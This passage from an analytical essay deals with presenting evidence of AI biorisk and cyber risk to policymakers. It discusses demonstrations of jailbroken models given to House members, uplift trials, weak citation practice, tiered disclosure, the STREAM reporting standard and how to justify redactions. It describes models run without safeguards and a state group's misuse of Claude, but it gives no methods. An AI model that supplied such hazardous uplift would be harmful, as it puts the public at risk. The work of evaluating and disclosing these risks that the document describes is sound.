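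Google objected that it could not verify the results because it had been unable to review the research. It also said that an expert in such weapons should assess both the prompts and the answers. Hiregowdara replied that independent biologists and virologists had checked the outputs and found the steps "by and large correct".

This is a better response than most demonstrators could give, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Hiregowdara was relaying the judgment of experts the article doesn't name. "By and large" also leaves room for errors, and in laboratory work a single error may ruin the result. CivAI could go further by giving the full transcripts, in confidence, to Google and to a specialist both sides accept. Google would then have to say whether the answers were wrong.

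### The closed session for House members

On April 22, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and a Department of Homeland Security research centre invited every House member to a closed session. Members tried American and foreign models that had no working safeguards, according to a Politico report reprinted in the committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). The presenters concealed the models' names so that the session did not reveal which ones were most useful.

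They had less control over what the members said afterwards. Politico published the story the same day, citing several people who had been in the room. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, told reporters that he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress, and described the kinds of advice it gave. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, said most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". The names stayed secret, but Ogles's remark is close to the message al-Zawahiri took from his enemies' warnings.

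The committee announced no bill in its statement. In June, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) described a House Republican who was "scared" after a closed-door demonstration, possibly the same one. The member thought most colleagues didn't grasp what it meant. Fear had lasted or spread, but it is hard to tell from the article what the member wanted Congress to do.

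Letting members type their own questions made the session more convincing, because nobody could suspect a rehearsed trick, but the presenters could not check the answers before an audience read them. For biological or cyber topics, it would be safer to prepare the questions, cover the hazardous parts of the answers and leave no copies behind. The presenter can also agree with the hosts on what members will tell reporters, although nobody can enforce the agreement.

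### What a demonstration proves about uplift

CivAI describes its evidence as "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible" because people can interact with it themselves. This is nearly true for some subjects. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes an earlier CivAI event where Josh Lowenthal, a California legislator, let the group imitate his face and voice. Lowenthal, who was well placed to judge his own likeness, called the results "strikingly accurate".

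A legislator who reads instructions for making a pathogen is in a much weaker position. The answer may be wrong in a way that only a virologist would notice. It may also be correct but no better than what the same person could have found with a search engine. Suppose that a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous task is *p*₀ with a search engine and *p*₁ with a chatbot as well. The uplift is then

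*p*₁ − *p*₀.

A demonstration measures neither number. If the beginner would fail at the laboratory bench anyway, both are close to zero, however fluent the instructions.

Casagrande's written statement reports a small trial, run by RAND with his team's help, in which groups planned a biological attack on paper. Groups with an AI model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan than groups with only the internet, but there was no significant difference on the science. He called the result preliminary because few groups took part, and said the lack of large comparisons was a major shortcoming of the work so far. The officials who had seen the test tubes that spring could easily have come away with a firmer view than his evidence supported.

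The House demonstration included a comparison, but for a different purpose. In research that the presenters gave to reporters, users asked two models to plan an attack on a public event. The model with safeguards refused, and the one without them gave step-by-step instructions. This is good evidence that safeguards change how a model responds, which matters to a legislator deciding whether to rely on them. It is weak evidence of how much either model would add to what an attacker could already find.

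Real cases can help show whether anyone with relevant skills would try to use a model for biological weapons development, which no staged demonstration can establish. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This doesn't measure how much the models would have helped them.

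None of this means the uplift is small. Casagrande's team also tested versions of a model that simulated its performance several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse on the same questions. He expected the next generation to make fewer mistakes, and models have improved a great deal since. A demonstration is most useful for disproving a claim that a model will never do something, and it can also persuade a busy official to read the study. The presenter should say plainly which purpose the demonstration serves. CivAI's founders told Pluribus News that they don't recommend particular policies. This probably helps them get meetings with both parties, but it leaves an alarmed audience to work out the remedy alone.

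### Different versions for different readers

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences versions of the same finding at different levels of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses this approach in its report on a workshop of 22 experts. A risk model, as the paper uses the term, breaks a possible attack into steps and estimates how likely each one is and how much harm would follow. The participants favoured sharing the broad conclusions widely and keeping detailed scenarios and numerical estimates for trusted technical bodies, which would receive information according to their security clearance or legal duties.

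The workshop participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model may often be more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and are harder to apply elsewhere. A policy brief could, for example, describe the general stages at which safeguards might stop an attacker without estimating which stage is weakest. But some structural detail is hazardous too, and the participants wanted to restrict parts of it, though they had not settled exactly which parts.

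The invented chatbot trial already has a public version and a private one for the developer. Committee staff drafting a testing requirement could receive a third version that describes the kinds of task the model helped with more fully than the public one. Only the developer and a specialist agency need the transcripts, because they can check the answers and repair the safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used two tiers in 2023. He warned legislators publicly in general terms and, as Fox News reported, said the company had briefed officials on its assessment.

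Jackson and colleagues point out that organisations may also avoid disclosing a danger before there is a remedy because they fear being sued or embarrassed. Workshop participants proposed legal protection for those who report in good faith. Without that protection, a developer might have good reason to tell the agency no more than it tells the public.

Information can also leak from one tier to another. The House session reached the press within hours, which supports the RAND expert's warning about sharing results with governments. A writer should assume that anything in a closed briefing could become public, and ask whether the recipient's ability to act justifies that risk. It often justifies naming a careless supplier, but it is much harder to justify giving a legislator the model's full instructions.

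## Keeping the case convincing when evidence is withheld

A legislator who never sees the model's instructions has to take somebody's word for how good they were. Sceptics are right to dislike this, because nobody else who hasn't seen the instructions can check the claim, and a person with weak evidence would also say "too dangerous to publish". The speaker may also have something to gain. A developer might play a danger down to avoid delaying a product, or play it up to bring in rules that smaller competitors can't afford. An advocacy group may depend on donors who already believe in the danger. Normally rivals would have a motive to look for mistakes in such claims, but they can't find mistakes in data they have never seen. In the botulinum case, the decision to withhold a sequence helped a mistake persist.

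### Two warnings to the Senate

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive testified to a Senate subcommittee about a six-month research effort with biosecurity experts. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that some steps in causing biological harm depend on knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. AI models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a private briefing.

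The wording is careful, but it gives a sceptic almost no way to test the claim. "Some" could mean two steps out of fifty, or forty. Amodei didn't say how the experts graded the answers or how well a person with a search engine would have done. He said that the officials he had briefed all found the results "disquieting", but their reaction doesn't show how capable the models were. He also saw a substantial risk that within two or three years models without safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces. That period is over, but outsiders can't check the prediction because they have no list of the pieces.

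Two months later Jeff Alstott of RAND made a stronger claim to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He said that existing AI was "already capable of assisting" non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics, including their conception, design and implementation. Because "assisting" is vague, the claim could be true even if a search engine would have helped just as much, but a senator would probably assume that AI helped more.

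### What RAND's test showed

RAND tested the question in a January 2024 report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers each planned an attack on paper. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and a plan's "viability" was the geometric mean of the two scores.

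Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans counted as satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues didn't name the chatbots or print the plans, but they did publish every team's score. This lets a reader calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of having a chatbot (allowing for unequal variances):

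−0.22 ± 1.0, or about −1.2 to +0.8.

Twelve teams were too few to tell whether the chatbots had made the plans much worse or improved them by most of a point. RAND nevertheless announced that "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and Walsh (2024) objected that this may overstate the findings of a study that tested only planning.

Readers can also catch smaller problems. The report puts biological attacks at 0.0001 percent of recorded terrorist attacks, but 36 out of 209,706 is about 0.017 percent. None of these checks requires knowing how to plan an attack.

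The study doesn't refute Amodei, because he was describing answers to difficult questions rather than whole plans. It is more awkward for Alstott, because he had described the assistance as already available and his own institution could not detect it.

### What later evidence has changed

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is stronger in both directions. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that three 2024 models could already guide a motivated user through demanding laboratory work. They based this on their own conversations with the models, which are evidence that the guidance was accurate but don't measure how a beginner would have done with and without it.

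*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has a comparison group of novices with only the internet. They answered about 5 percent of questions correctly on computer-based biology tasks, while novices with AI answered over 17 percent correctly. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large effect. On one long-form virology test, AI made no clear difference.

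The laboratory results are less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, 153 people took part, and only 5 to 7 percent of each group completed the three core tasks. AI gave no significant help. That is four or five people in each group of about 76, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The models it tested also date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's.

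A witness can now say that AI makes novices much better at answering difficult biology questions, but these trials don't show that it lets them do the laboratory work.

### Where the footnotes lead

A brief can look well supported even when its sources offer little evidence. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn traced the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the research group GovAI. The GovAI paper argued that some future models might be too dangerous to make publicly downloadable.

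Several citations were to company statements, including Amodei's testimony, whose data outsiders couldn't see. Another was to a review that left open whether chatbots taught dangerous topics any better than search engines. In the main experiment on the list, students questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic, but no group tried the same thing with a search engine. The review and another document on the list both cited this experiment, so several footnotes depended on the same test.

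A later paper by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, also lacked a control group that used Google. One author replied in the comments that including one would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The author agreed that the paper did not show a significant increase in risk from current open models, but still expected future ones to act as cheap expert tutors. The team had considered a control group and decided against it, but was now thinking of adding one. This was still possible because the paper had left out most of the details that participants were supposed to find.

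This is a useful argument for careful redaction, since new participants couldn't just read the answers in the paper. But secrecy didn't justify leaving out a group with a search engine, because reporting that the group did well would not be hazardous.

Some commenters thought 1a3orn had been unfair, because GovAI's paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were already too risky. That weakens the charge of propaganda, but readers are still entitled to expect a footnote to cite evidence.

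Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found similar weaknesses across the field. Studies were often speculative, with immature methods and limited transparency. In one of the four early uplift studies they compared, a test of Claude 3, Anthropic gave neither the number of participants nor their expertise, and reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues then wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase, which their table doesn't establish for Claude 3. Because Anthropic hadn't made the significance clear, sceptics could easily count the result as negative.

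### Separating the hazard from the study design

The best answer to the sceptic is to withhold the hazardous content and publish the study design. Developers have often withheld both. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet as a sign of significant extra risk. Those people scored 25 percent, and

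5 × 25 percent = 125 percent.

The threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100 percent, but Anthropic didn't give the range. It is hard to see how knowing the range would help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified but doubt that it explains omissions like this one. They had to take the developers' word for most unpublished tests, but still thought Anthropic's extra precautions for the model were largely right.

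Review rules that remove "methodology", as RAND's worked example does, can cause the same problem unless the reviewer divides up the methodology first:

| Part of the test | Publish | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many, their training, how the researchers recruited them | Names |
| Comparison | What the other group could use and for how long | Usually nothing |
| Task | The kind of task and how hard it is | The organism, protocol or target |
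| Scoring | The scale and its range, who graded, how often graders agreed | The answer key |
| Results | Averages, uncertainty, number of attempts | Scores for single steps, if they show where a model helps most |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on | How anyone got round them |

The model's name is a harder case, because hiding it from attackers also stops anyone else from repeating the test. A developer's report on its own model has to name it. A brief comparing companies could give the models' release dates instead, and the names could go to an agency.

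### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned this kind of division into a standard for model reports, the documents in which developers describe a model's safety tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. The standard's 28 criteria cover tests made up of set questions about chemistry and biology.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to begin with the threat model, including the type of attacker and the AI capability that would matter. Developers should say in advance, if they can, which scores would show that a model has or lacks that capability. In their hypothetical example, undergraduates score 60 percent on a test, so a lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score only means that more testing is needed. Developers should also report the number of questions, the grading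 method, the model version, the safeguards in place, the uncertainty in the results and a human score for comparison. They should also describe what would prove their conclusion wrong and any serious disagreement about it.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend redacting part of the text of sensitive items. Their sample question hides the organism and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see how many steps the answer had, roughly how long they were, and that the question was about average in difficulty. If even this would reveal too much, the developer can show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The developer then loses no marks for the omission.

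A high score under STREAM means only that the reporting is good. A badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly, and outsiders can then see what is wrong with it.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used the STREAM standard to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the developers had not broken any promise. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the information. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what result would overturn the conclusion.

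The developers also left out different things. All three used some form of the same virology test, but Google reported confidence intervals and no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human score and no confidence intervals. Since at least one developer published each item, both were publishable.

A harmless detail, such as a test's format, can change how results are interpreted. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version with one correct choice per question, which hid an improvement. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required models to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

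### Reviewers, reasons and ranges

An outside reviewer who sees the full version can answer the suspicion that a redaction hides weak evidence. Without one, critics can object that they can't check the evidence, as Google did when it complained that it couldn't examine CivAI's research. The novice laboratory trial had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, who weighed the risks of publishing and authorised it. But two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A more independent reviewer would have no stake in the result. The reviewer should state what he or she read, and whether the public summary is fair as well as safe.

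The writer should also give a reason for each redaction, because readers should react differently to "trade secret" than to "public safety". Others could copy the rule in California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI developers that took effect in January 2026. Developers may redact the safety documents they must publish if the redaction protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. In a brief or testimony, the reason can fit in a one-line note such as "two laboratory steps removed, about 100 words, public safety".

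Risk estimates can also help if they come with ranges. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) estimated the yearly chance that one person or a very small group would deliberately start an epidemic. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus, and also helped with planning an attack, the chance would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent without new precautions.

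The 90 percent ranges were 0.02 to 1.4 percent before the change and 0.15 to 13 percent after it. They overlap, so "a nearly sevenfold increase" would make the estimate sound much more certain than it is. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. Righetti also published the model as a web calculator in which readers can change the assumptions.

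Many of the inputs are educated guesses, and giving them as ranges doesn't fix that. But a senator who thinks far fewer people would attempt such an attack can replace that number and see how much the result changes, which isn't possible if the brief says only that there is "a substantial risk".

### Evidence about cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to run much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Security researchers complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that other organisations use to check their own networks for the same attackers.

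Publishing such traces usually helps defenders more than attackers, although it can warn the attackers to change their tools. Anthropic could have given the traces to defenders privately and said publicly that it had done so. An outside reviewer would have needed the logs, not just the traces, to judge how much of the work Claude did.

A published account of a test can give readers much more to judge without including an exploit. In the invented brief, an AI agent broke into seven of ten simulated hospital networks. The brief's author could add what each attempt cost and how an earlier model did on the same networks. The author could also say whether the agent's safeguards were off, whether anyone was defending the networks, and whether the agent started with any extra access.

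The last three facts may make the result less impressive, and a writer who volunteers them gives readers good reason to trust the rest. Legislators can also see from them what the test leaves open, such as whether the agent would succeed against a hospital with an alert security team. An attacker learns that the agent is capable, which is an attention hazard, but gets no working exploit.

### Amodei's claim, rewritten

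Amodei could have told the senators much more in 2023 without adding any biological detail. Every figure, date and reviewer in the version below is invented, and it is not a reconstruction of Anthropic's study.

> [Invented example] From January to June 2023 we asked our model 60 questions about steps that specialists say textbooks and websites don't explain. We asked each question ten times with the model's safeguards off. Three outside biologists graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The model answered 24 questions correctly at least once, but only 6 correctly at least nine times out of ten. Its average score was 22 percent (95 percent interval: 14 to 30). Science graduates with a search engine averaged 15 percent. We did not test whether the answers would help anyone in a laboratory. We have removed the questions, the answers and the scores for each topic because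 they would show where a model is most useful. A government institute has read all of this material, and we attach its statement on our grading. We estimate a 40 percent chance that by July 2026 a model without safeguards will answer at least 54 of these questions correctly nine times out of ten.

The figure "24 questions out of 60" replaces the word "incompletely", and "6" replaces "unreliably". A sceptic can point out that the model's lead over the graduates might be due to chance, since 15 percent lies inside the interval. In 2026 the institute can ask a newer model the same 60 questions and publish the score.

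The written statement has room for all of this. For the oral summary, a witness could say:

> [Invented example] Our model got two in five of the hard questions right at least once, but only one in ten reliably. We can't yet say it beats a search engine. A government institute has seen everything we left out, and you can ask it whether our summary is fair.
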